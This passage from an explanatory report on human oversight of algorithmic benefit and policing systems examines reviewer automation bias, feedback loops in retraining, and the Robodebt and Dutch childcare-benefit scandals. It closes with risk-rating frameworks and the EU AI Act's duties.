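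Workers also made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves. Their accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A small bonus for accuracy made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Training or selection may reduce deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in about 8 per cent of easy identification tasks, compared with 18 per cent for the general public. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelling text in their own field mostly recognised wrong suggestions but took less initiative. This loss of initiative is a concern for any office whose reviewers see only what the system has flagged.

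Green was right that requiring human review doesn't make it effective, but the Colorado trial suggests he was too pessimistic about what people can do when the task suits them.

### When a reviewer's approval becomes training data

Weak review lets errors through, and an office may then use the reviewers' mistaken decisions as labels. Suppose the invented benefits office looks for any wrong payment, whether or not there was fraud. Its model flags 500 claims, of which 150 are wrong and 350 are sound. Reviewers confirm the flags on all 150 wrong claims and on 315 (90 per cent) of the sound ones, and overrule the model on the other 35.

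The file now shows 465 confirmed cases. The model's measured precision, meaning the share of flagged claims recorded as wrong, rises from 30 to 93 per cent, although the model's accuracy has not changed. Review has also barely helped the claimants, since only 32 per cent of the 465 people whose payments the office will now cut were paid wrongly.

Retraining then teaches the model to predict what reviewers approve. If a group of flagged claims has a true error rate of *p*, and reviewers wrongly confirm a share *c* of the sound ones, the recorded error rate is

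*p* + *c*(1 − *p*).

When *c* is 0.9, this becomes 0.9 + 0.1*p*, so any real difference between groups shrinks to a tenth of its size. Suppose half the flagged claims lack a payslip and 40 per cent of those are wrong, while the other half involve a recent change of address and 20 per cent of those are wrong. The records will show 94 and 92 per cent as wrong. The office could have used the two-to-one difference to decide where to look first, but its reviewers' decisions have almost removed it from the records.

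The new scores are also far too high. If the office automatically suspends payments above 90 per cent, both groups now qualify for suspension, although neither came close before. The 9,500 unreviewed claims go into the file as correct, so the model learns to separate a group with a recorded error rate of 93 per cent from one with a recorded rate of zero. Next year it will flag the same kinds of claim with more confidence. A manager who sees 93 per cent precision may reasonably question whether the office needs to pay reviewers.

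The 35 overruled claims can also bias the model. If reviewers overruled the system mainly for claimants who argued well on the telephone, the retrained model will favour people with records like those claimants'.

Reviewers who wrongly upheld the system's decision in 90 per cent of sound cases would be unusually bad. But workers in Beck and colleagues' study accepted 69 per cent of the errors that depended on a rule, and at that rate the office's measured precision would still be 78 per cent. There is less evidence for the retraining step. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites research on how bias grows when models train on data they have labelled themselves. Retraining on the decisions of a reviewer who confirms nearly everything is similar. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) warns that people who accept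 wrong suggestions may reinforce the model at its next update, though its own annotators stayed fairly critical.

### What a reviewer needs

The office's reviewers need information beyond the model's inputs, because a person who sees only the same file is unlikely to improve on a formula. The Colorado teams, for example, had the allegation, and a benefits reviewer might have a payslip, a phone call with the claimant or a note from another department.

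Reviewers should also know, in plain terms, how often a flag is wrong. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports interviews with 27 public-sector practitioners, one of whom had built a model of road accidents for a police department. Senior managers saw accuracy near 100 per cent, because almost no journey ends in a crash, but only one in five of the model's warnings was right. The modeller found that people understood "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow". The benefits office could print on every flagged claim that seven in ten such claims are sound.

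Reviewers need time as much as information. Green, quoted in a University of Michigan article by Hindi (2025), says that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases. Output targets make this worse. Suppose confirming the system's decision on a claim takes 10 minutes, while clearing a sound claim takes 40, because the reviewer has to find a document and write down reasons. A reviewer with a target of 20 claims per seven-and-a-half-hour day will receive about 14 sound ones. Clearing all of these and confirming the other six would take more than ten hours. Even a conscientious reviewer could clear only eight of the 14 and still meet the target, so the target alone causes six wrong decisions a day.

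The office could drop the target or give reviewers credit for the time each outcome needs. It could also require written reasons both for confirming a claim and for clearing one, because reviewers will disagree with the system less often if only disagreement creates paperwork.

Giving reviewers formal authority to overrule the system isn't enough either, because they may hesitate to use it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model officials who treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it, such as a judge who is wary of releasing somebody the system rates as high risk. Evidence from bail hearings fits this. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, probably because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended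 leniency.

That effect happened to help defendants. In a fraud office, the recommendation usually goes against the claimant, and a reviewer who overrides it takes the blame alone if the claim later proves fraudulent. The office should therefore treat a mistaken clearance no more harshly than a mistaken confirmation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system not harm reviewers' careers, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

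None of this reveals whether the reviewers are right. The office needs blind review to find out, with a second reviewer judging each claim without knowing the score, the flag or the first decision. The sample has to include unflagged claims. Otherwise the second reviewer knows that every claim was flagged, and nobody checks for cases the model missed. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a study of people correcting boxes that a model had drawn on images, shows why unflagged claims need attention. Reviewers made fewer changes to boxes marked as low in uncertainty, which saves effort if the marking is accurate but leaves errors uncorrected if it isn't.

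Suppose the office mixes 100 flagged claims with 100 unflagged ones. Of the flagged claims, the first reviewers confirmed 93, but the blind reviewers find only about 30 wrong. Chance could move that figure as low as 21 or as high as 39, which is far too little to explain the gap. The office can also retrain on these 200 labels if it counts each flagged claim five times and each unflagged claim 95 times to restore their true proportions.

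Blind review stops reviewers from deferring to the score, but it doesn't remove prejudices or mistakes that they all share. If everyone in the office misreads a rule about exempt income, the second reviewer will repeat the first one's mistake. An outside specialist should therefore check some of the sample.

### Reading the override rate

Most offices can count how often reviewers overrule the system, and some guidance that Green discusses treats a reviewer who always agrees with it as equivalent to automation. The count is meaningful only when compared with how often reviewers should overrule the system. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, they should overrule it in about one case in 20. In the example, they should have overruled the system 70 per cent of the time but did so only 7 per cent of the time.

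*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) gives an example of a healthier comparison. The model marked video segments that might break a platform's rules, and its developers had tuned it so that about 40 per cent of its marks would be right. Reviewers accepted 35 per cent. More than half of the violations they reported had no mark, so they were still watching the rest of the video. The researchers also tested the model on labels that people had produced without seeing its suggestions.

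| Figure | Warning sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged cases overruled | Near zero, while blind review finds many sound cases | If blind review agrees with the reviewers, the model is simply accurate |
| The same share in each office | Much wider variation than chance allows | Offices may receive different kinds of case |
| Accuracy of overrides | No better than overruling the same number at random | There may be too few to judge |
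| Known errors slipped into the caseload | Reviewers miss most of those that turn on a rule | The planted cases may be unrealistic |
| Time spent on each case | Shorter than it takes to open the documents | Some cases really are simple |

Chance alone produces less variation between offices than managers may expect. If every office received similar claims and overruled the system on the 70 per cent that were sound, nearly all offices with 200 reviews would report a rate between 64 and 76 per cent. Rates of 5 per cent in one town and 60 per cent in another would mean that a claimant's result depends on which office reviews the claim, and a national average would hide this.

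A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are exercising good judgment. Officials sometimes reject a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A tax official told Veale and colleagues that people lose faith in a model that leaves out their favourite warning sign, regardless of its results. Liu and colleagues note that staff who disagree with a system's goals may ignore it. Overrides can also be unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in which departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. An auditor should therefore break down the overrides by group and check a sample of them against what later happened.

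### Asking people before deployment

A reviewer can overrule a score in one case but can't usually question whether the government should be making that kind of prediction. People outside the office can raise that question if they are consulted early enough. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) held a one-day workshop in the United Kingdom with 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics. About half belonged to ethnic minorities. Mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI and rated them green for low risk, amber for use only in specific contexts with rigorous checks, or red for "do not deploy".

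| Proposed use | Ratings from the groups | Main objection or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | Four red | Biased at its root, with no clear benefit |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | Three red, two amber | At most one aid among several for the officer who decides |
| Predicting who will become a victim | Two red, three amber | Officers stay accountable, and survivors help to design it |
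| Mapping crime hot spots | Three amber | Use more than arrest data, and don't aim for more arrests |
| Live facial recognition | Three amber | Only for serious crime, with checks for bias in the watchlist |
| Summarising community feedback | Three green, two amber | Inform decisions without driving them |

According to the paper, participants rejected three uses outright, but predicting reoffending was the only one marked red by every group that rated it. They suggested that this system should instead address what would help a person not to reoffend. They accepted the idea of hot spot maps but objected to the data and the purpose, and they identified the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues had analysed. They also complained that developers offer a "human in the loop" as a remedy without explaining how it would work.

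The conditions participants set matter more than the colour ratings they give. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused live facial recognition because a study it had commissioned found that the technology performed significantly differently for Black people. A force that had recorded only "amber" from such a meeting would have missed the participants' demand for evidence on this point.

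The thirty participants were too few and their experience too unusual to represent the public. The organisers recruited mainly through the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce disparities affecting Black people, so most of the community representatives already worked with the police. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that people who regard such cooperation as a mistake were absent, and one participant noted that young people were missing. Some community representatives hesitated to speak at first because they lacked technical knowledge, while police officers who knew no more about AI spoke readily. Jorgensen and colleagues also say that citing the results as support for adopting a technology or as proof of consultation would be a misuse.

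An organiser need not push such a group towards agreement. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) argue in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* that there are several publics with competing interests, and that deliberation can be useful even if it ends in disagreement. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, a vote on which measure of fairness to use would hide those interests. A written record of each side's reasons would show the minister whom the chosen measure favours.

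### People the model never selects

Someone whose benefit an office stops knows about it and can appeal, even if the office ignores the appeal, but a person the model passes over gets no letter. In the Colorado county, families the teams decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been reported before without anyone investigating. No reviewer of flagged cases would have seen those children, and most could not have complained for themselves.

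In the benefits office, some of the claimants the model does not flag are paid less than they are legally entitled to. If 3 per cent of the 9,500 unflagged claims were wrong, the model would have missed 285 wrong claims, nearly twice as many as it found. The underpaid claimants would gain from a review, but they may not know they have been underpaid, so they are unlikely to come to a consultation about the model.

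Other people and records can supply part of what those missed by the system would have said. The Colorado researchers used hospital records, which covered children whether or not the agency had investigated them. An office can get similar evidence from blind review of unflagged claims, provided that it pays any arrears it discovers. The organisers of a deliberation could reserve places for welfare advisers, teachers, hospital staff and others who meet the people the system misses. These stand-ins also miss people, since an adviser meets only those who ask for advice. The office should therefore give them the results of the blind review before they discuss the system, including how many unflagged people the office had underpaid.

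## How errors went uncorrected in Australian and Dutch benefit systems

Benefit offices in Australia and the Netherlands received appeals, court rulings and complaints for years while they kept demanding money that many people did not owe. Unlike blind reviews and consultations, which an office has to organise, these warnings arrived without the offices asking for them. Official inquiries later traced who had received the warnings and how they responded.

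### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt was an automated rule, not machine learning. It had no training data, and its formula stayed the same whatever the results. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

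1. The department took a person's pay for the year from tax office records.
2. It divided the total equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each share with the income the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the share was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person did not show this, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Their A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the rule wrongly assigns them A$500 of income in every benefit fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the rule produces a false overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, brings the demand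 to A$2,860, although the person owes nothing. Averaging also understates their pay in the working fortnights, but they received no benefit then, so the errors don't cancel out.

Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially badly affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

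Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's pay had been regular. Compliance officers could also ask employers for details. Robodebt required recipients to find proof of what they had earned up to five years earlier, and treated a failure to respond as confirming the debt. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond. The royal commission, in passages reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 per cent of its interventions would produce debts that were probably wrong.

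Non-response also made the scheme's results look better than they were. About 80 per cent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. But the 80 per cent could include people who never opened the letter, so the figure was a poor measure of how many debts were real.

### Legal advice and savings targets

Human Services ran the payments, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging income might not be consistent with that law, which required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. According to a summary of the royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Human Services also found in 2014 that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff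 calculated by hand.

In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Human Services officials responded by removing the references to averaging from the plan's description. In March the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending, with an assurance that "there would be no change to how income is assessed".

The royal commission attributes this largely to pressure for savings. The minister had publicly promised savings, and officials knew how much they mattered to the government. A manager also stopped a brief that staff had drafted to tell the head of Human Services about the pilot's poor results. The commission could not establish whether the department head heard about them some other way.

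The government expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. Officials had found hundreds of thousands of past mismatches between tax and benefit records and assumed that these meant large debts, though a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of the years involved and, the commission thought, had probably found most of the overpayments. Officials made a selective-labels error in the budget by expecting the unexamined files to resemble the ones that staff had thought worth examining.

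Although the formula was fixed, the scheme had a feedback loop. The formula produced debts, the department counted them as savings, and the savings were a reason to send more notices. Throughout 2016 managers told the minister about record numbers of reviews but not about their staff's concerns. The government extended the scheme to more years of records in its 2015 and 2016 budget updates. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

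### Warnings from staff, tribunals and outside lawyers

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The royal commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns. That same month, another staff member told a journalist that officers could not check the automated result against evidence people had already supplied.

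The minister responsible for Human Services, Alan Tudge, then added a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. Human review was limited here too, because an officer who checked that each step followed the rule could not correct the rule itself.

On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, later admitted she had never read the ruling (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The department's chief lawyer had a summary of it by 18 May. Neither took the steps needed to find out what the ruling meant for other debts.

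The tribunal's rulings also stayed out of public view. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the department could accept a loss and keep using the same method in later cases.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice. It then supplied the advice along with a newer opinion in favour of the scheme and a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. The inquiry it had helped to mislead gave the department a defence, though accounts of the findings differ. The National Anti-Corruption Commission states that the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with the law. The royal commission's more qualified account is that the Ombudsman relied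 heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services, and that officials later told a new minister the report had endorsed more than it did.

More warnings followed. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference, and the chief lawyer sent Campbell a summary that evening. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Social Services paid for the advice but never had it finalised. The scheme was still issuing unlawful debts more than a year later.

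Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. The government tried to end both cases without a judgment on averaging, but Masterton's case led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September that averaging was unlawful. The minister did not hear of this until 29 October, and the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging on 19 November, 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. The government has since acknowledged that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, when the faults were already apparent.

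### What Robodebt cost

The royal commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million, less than 9 per cent of the forecast, and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back. The government cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts and refunded the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid towards them. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and said it was confident there had been other such deaths.

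The first class-action settlement provided A$112 million but did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered, so the claimants returned to court. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that claimants should receive them before the end of 2026.

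Inquiries have disagreed about individual blame. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not behaved corruptly. Whether they were corrupt is a narrower question than whether they should have stopped the scheme, and the royal commission severely criticised both Campbell and Morrison. The anti-corruption commission referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

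### The Dutch model and the all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch system did use machine learning. Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the tax administration's benefits office settles the final amount later. From 2013 the office used a risk-classification model to pick applications for officials to check by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which investigated in 2020, described the model as self-learning and trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model was separate from SyRI, a system for combining government data, which a Dutch court halted in 2020.

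One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found that the office did not need this information to assess risk, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The office removed the indicator in October 2018. In 2021, the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using the indicator and for other misuse of nationality data.

Under a separate rule, the benefits office held that selected families had no right to any benefit if they could not prove they had paid the full cost of childcare. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can prove they paid €11,500 but have lost a receipt for the other €500. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit by five sixths of the missing amount, or about €417. The benefits office would demand back all €10,000, about 24 times as much.

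Selection, investigation and recovery could reinforce one another:

- **Selection.** The model sent officials to some families more often than others, so officials found more gaps in those families' paperwork.
- **Investigation.** Parents often did not know which document was missing. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials in turn did not know why the model had selected a case.
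- **Recovery.** Under the all-or-nothing rule, a family with a lost receipt ended up in the same position as one that had invented its childcare, with no entitlement and a debt for the full amount. The office could also accuse parents of intent or gross negligence and then refuse them a normal payment plan.

If the office recorded both kinds of family as "incorrect" and trained on those labels, the model would learn to flag people with incomplete paperwork as readily as people who cheated. A label based on the amount recovered would be no better, since the office could recover as much over a lost receipt as over a fraud. Amnesty argued that the model's self-learning design created a discriminatory loop. To measure the loop's strength, an auditor would need the training file for each version, marked to show which cases the model had selected.

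### Separating the model from the law and the officials

Many of the parents at the centre of the affair came to officials' attention through investigations of childminding agencies, not through the model. After a scandal over organised benefit fraud in 2013, the tax administration set up a team to investigate people who might be helping others to cheat, including these agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to all the parents who used it. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 such families in 2017, found it disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.

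In the receipt example, checking 100 families with the same small gap produces €1 million in debts under the all-or-nothing rule and about €42,000 under a proportional rule. Changing the rule would cut the total by 96 per cent, but the office would still discriminate by selecting families with a score that uses nationality. Choosing the 100 families at random would spread the debts more fairly, but the total would still be €1 million under the all-or-nothing rule. An inquiry therefore has to assess the debt rule and the selection method separately.

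Amnesty's account of the Dutch case centred on the algorithm and racial profiling. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, gave more weight to harsh legislation, the treatment of parents as a group and the failure of ministers, parliament and the courts to protect them. The government resigned the following month. The two accounts are compatible but lead to different remedies. A country that acted only on Amnesty's account might repair its model and keep a ruinous penalty, whereas acting only on the committee's findings might mean overlooking whom officials were checking.

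People also disagree about how far the law itself was to blame. Officials maintained that it left them no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, agreed. On 23 October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and allowed proportional recovery, although parliament had not changed the relevant law. Officials and judges could therefore have abandoned the strict interpretation earlier, and the court acknowledged in a 2021 review that it had kept to it for too long. But the legislation had no clear hardship clause, so the politicians who wrote it share the responsibility.

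Other faults plainly lay in how officials acted. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, advised that the office had wronged parents in one of the group investigations and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020.

### Dutch redress in 2026

The Dutch state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. According to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026), officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases. Compensation for further losses is taking longer.

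Parents can claim those losses through a government website, MijnHerstel, or through a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), which listens to their story and works out an amount. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), four in five choose the foundation, although it takes three times as long as the website, which can produce an offer in a month. Moinat's parliamentary question in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) refers to a wait of 180 days before the foundation takes up a claim.

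The government wants every parent entitled to this extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month in September but needed to complete at least 675. At 300 a month for the remaining 15 months, more than 5,000 parents would miss the deadline. Palmen has set up a task force to speed up the work. In October the government also sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps, deadlines and support more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

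Redress for the affected parents' children is the least settled part. Authorities removed some of these children from their homes, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised reassessment of all their files will not go ahead for now. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other courts follow the ruling, the state may face claims from many more people than the parents it has recognised.

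### Why the warnings failed

In both countries, the responsible agency required people to prove their innocence and treated missing evidence as evidence against them. Both governments had promised to be tough on benefit fraud, so a large number of recoveries looked like success. Lawyers inside both governments identified serious faults, but managers did not act on their advice.

Australian tribunal members identified the fault early, but the department disregarded them. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the harsh rule until 2019, so an overseer who counted only successful appeals would have found few and concluded that the office was acting correctly. The Dutch overseer needed to examine the size of the debts as well as their legality, and to ask why a missing receipt could cost a family a year's benefit.

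The technical remedies differ too. Robodebt had no model to retrain, and better data matching would not have supplied the fortnightly pay figures missing from the yearly totals, so the department had to abandon the rule. In the Dutch case, officials could have dropped nationality, corrected the labels after successful appeals and checked a random sample of applications. Those steps would have improved how officials selected families but not how they treated them afterwards. Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model for bias in a pilot and abandoned it before it came into routine use.

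### Signals to route back to the system's owners

An overseer could have assembled the following evidence while the systems were running:

| Signal | What it would have shown about Robodebt | What it would have shown about Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals within the office | From 2016, how often payslips reduced or cancelled an averaged debt | From 2014, how many parents could prove their childcare once they knew which document was missing |
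| Reversals by tribunals and courts | In March 2017, that averaging alone could not prove a debt | In October 2019, that the law allowed proportional recovery; before then, the lack of reversals was falsely reassuring |
| Staff warnings | In early 2016, that the process did not collect the facts needed to calculate a debt | In March 2017, that the office had wronged parents in a group investigation |
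| Complaint patterns | By December 2016, that people were disputing the same averaging method | By August 2017, that a whole group of families had received the same harsh treatment |
| Unpaid debts | From 2016, whether people repaid averaged debts less often than debts based on payslips | As soon as recovery began, that families owed far more than they could repay for childcare they had used |

Each signal needs the right comparison. Suppose an office issues 6,000 debts based on averaging and 4,000 based on payslips, and 2 per cent of people in each group appeal. Of the 120 appeals against averaged debts, 90 succeed, but only 8 of the 80 appeals against payslip debts do. A manager who divides the 98 successes by all 10,000 debts will report that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong. If an overseer instead calculates the share of appeals that succeeded for each method, they will find 75 per cent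 for averaged debts and 10 per cent for payslip debts.

Neither figure is the true error rate, because people who appeal are unusual. They may have stronger cases, better records or a lawyer. To estimate how many unchallenged averaged debts are wrong, the office needs to check a random sample of them, and should obtain the payslips itself.

One appeal can be enough to expose a problem with many debts. If a tribunal finds that a method can't prove a debt, rather than that an inspector misread one payslip, the office needs a list of every debt that relied on the method. Human Services could have compiled such a list, since it knew when it had used averaging. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, averaging contributed to between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts. Whoever receives a ruling should therefore record whether its reasoning applies to other cases, and the system's owner should reply in writing with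 the number affected.

A low repayment rate is a reason to check a sample of debts, but a high one doesn't prove that the debts are correct. People may fail to pay a genuine debt because they are poor, and may pay a false one because they are frightened or because the benefit office takes the money from their benefit or tax refund. The Australian government had collected about 43 per cent of the A$1.75 billion in debts that it eventually cancelled.

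The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several routes of this kind. It said the benefits agency should tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions, the tribunal should publish its rulings in such cases, and managers should have a process for answering frontline staff's concerns. It also said department heads should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations in full or in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

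A formal procedure for passing on rulings would not have been enough in 2017, because the department's chief lawyer already had a summary of the crucial ruling. An auditor should pick several recent rulings, staff warnings and groups of complaints, and trace each to the person who could change the system. The records should show when that person received it, what they decided and how many other cases they checked. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the savings target should also receive a copy of each, because in both countries the managers who could have acted on the warnings had reasons not to want them.

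## Setting legal duties, public records and conditions for stopping

A warning that reaches the right official achieves little if that official has no duty to act on it and no way to stop the system. But strict duties take staff time, and a government that imposed them on every translation tool would have less time for systems that can seriously harm people. It therefore has to decide how much oversight each system needs.

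### Rating the strength and impact of a loop

Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix for rating models as low, medium or high on two measures. Performative strength is how much a model's use changes the data on which its owner later trains or evaluates it. Performative impact is how large and severe the effects of that change are. It doesn't include a forecast's general importance. For example, a hurricane warning can save many lives, but its performative impact is negligible because it doesn't alter the storm's path.

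The matrix has nine cells, which the authors group into three zones:

| Zone | Cells | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Low strength with low or medium impact | Watch for changes that come from outside |
| Algorithmic management | Medium or high strength with low impact | Let software retrain the model, using methods that allow for feedback |
| Socio-technical governance | High impact at any strength | Put human governance first, avoid "black-box" retraining and redesign the model if necessary |

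These written definitions leave out two cells, which combine medium impact with medium or high strength. The paper gives online shopping recommendations and surge pricing as examples and suggests algorithmic remedies for both. A public office would be wiser to treat such cases as matters for governance, because its clients can't switch to another provider.

The Dutch childcare-benefit model belongs in the governance zone. It learned from applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and it helped choose which applications they checked, so the strength of the feedback loop was probably medium or high. The loop's impact was high if it kept sending officials back to the same families, because a family could lose a year's benefit over a missing receipt.

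The VIEWS conflict forecasts are harder to classify. As long as governments use them only as background for planning, their feedback effect is probably weak, although nobody has measured it. If a fund paid out automatically whenever a forecast crossed a threshold, the forecasts could change who received help and therefore the deaths in later training data. The same model would then move from observation to governance, so its owner should repeat the rating whenever its use changes.

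Fybish and Susnjak accept that the ratings are subjective. An auditor can make the first rating less subjective by counting how many labels in the training file exist only because of an earlier score.

A more serious limitation for public offices is that the matrix, read strictly, covers only the effects of feedback. Robodebt used a fixed formula and no training data, so it would rate low on both strength and performative impact and fall in the observation zone. The paper doesn't follow this strict reading in its own examples. It rates bail models as high impact partly because a defendant can lose their liberty, which would be true without any feedback. An office should therefore ask separately how much harm one wrong decision can do, and use either that answer or the matrix's, whichever is stricter.

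### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a caseworker then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A system that identifies flood-prone regions is not high-risk, but one that predicts how a wildfire will spread and also triggers the dispatch of emergency crews is. The action attached to a forecast can therefore change the system's legal class.

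The Act divides policing tools in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, a tool that estimates whether a detained person will reoffend is high-risk, but one that predicts where burglaries will happen is not, as long as it doesn't link the prediction to identifiable people. The Act's rule on feedback loops would therefore not cover the forecasts used to direct patrols, where researchers have studied such loops most closely.

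These examples are guidance and could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) were still open for comment when the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarised them in its *Essential Services Spotlight*.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

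### What the Act requires

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. A ministry that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

Article 15(4) is the most direct rule on feedback. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must design these systems to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any feedback loops that remain.

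It is unsettled whether this rule covers a model that staff retrain once a year. Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On that reading, the rule applies to a model that updates itself in use, but not to one that stays fixed until staff refit it each January. The rule's purpose supports a broader reading, because yearly retraining can also feed a model's own results back into it, but the narrow reading fits the wording better. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15, so an overseer shouldn't rely on it alone.

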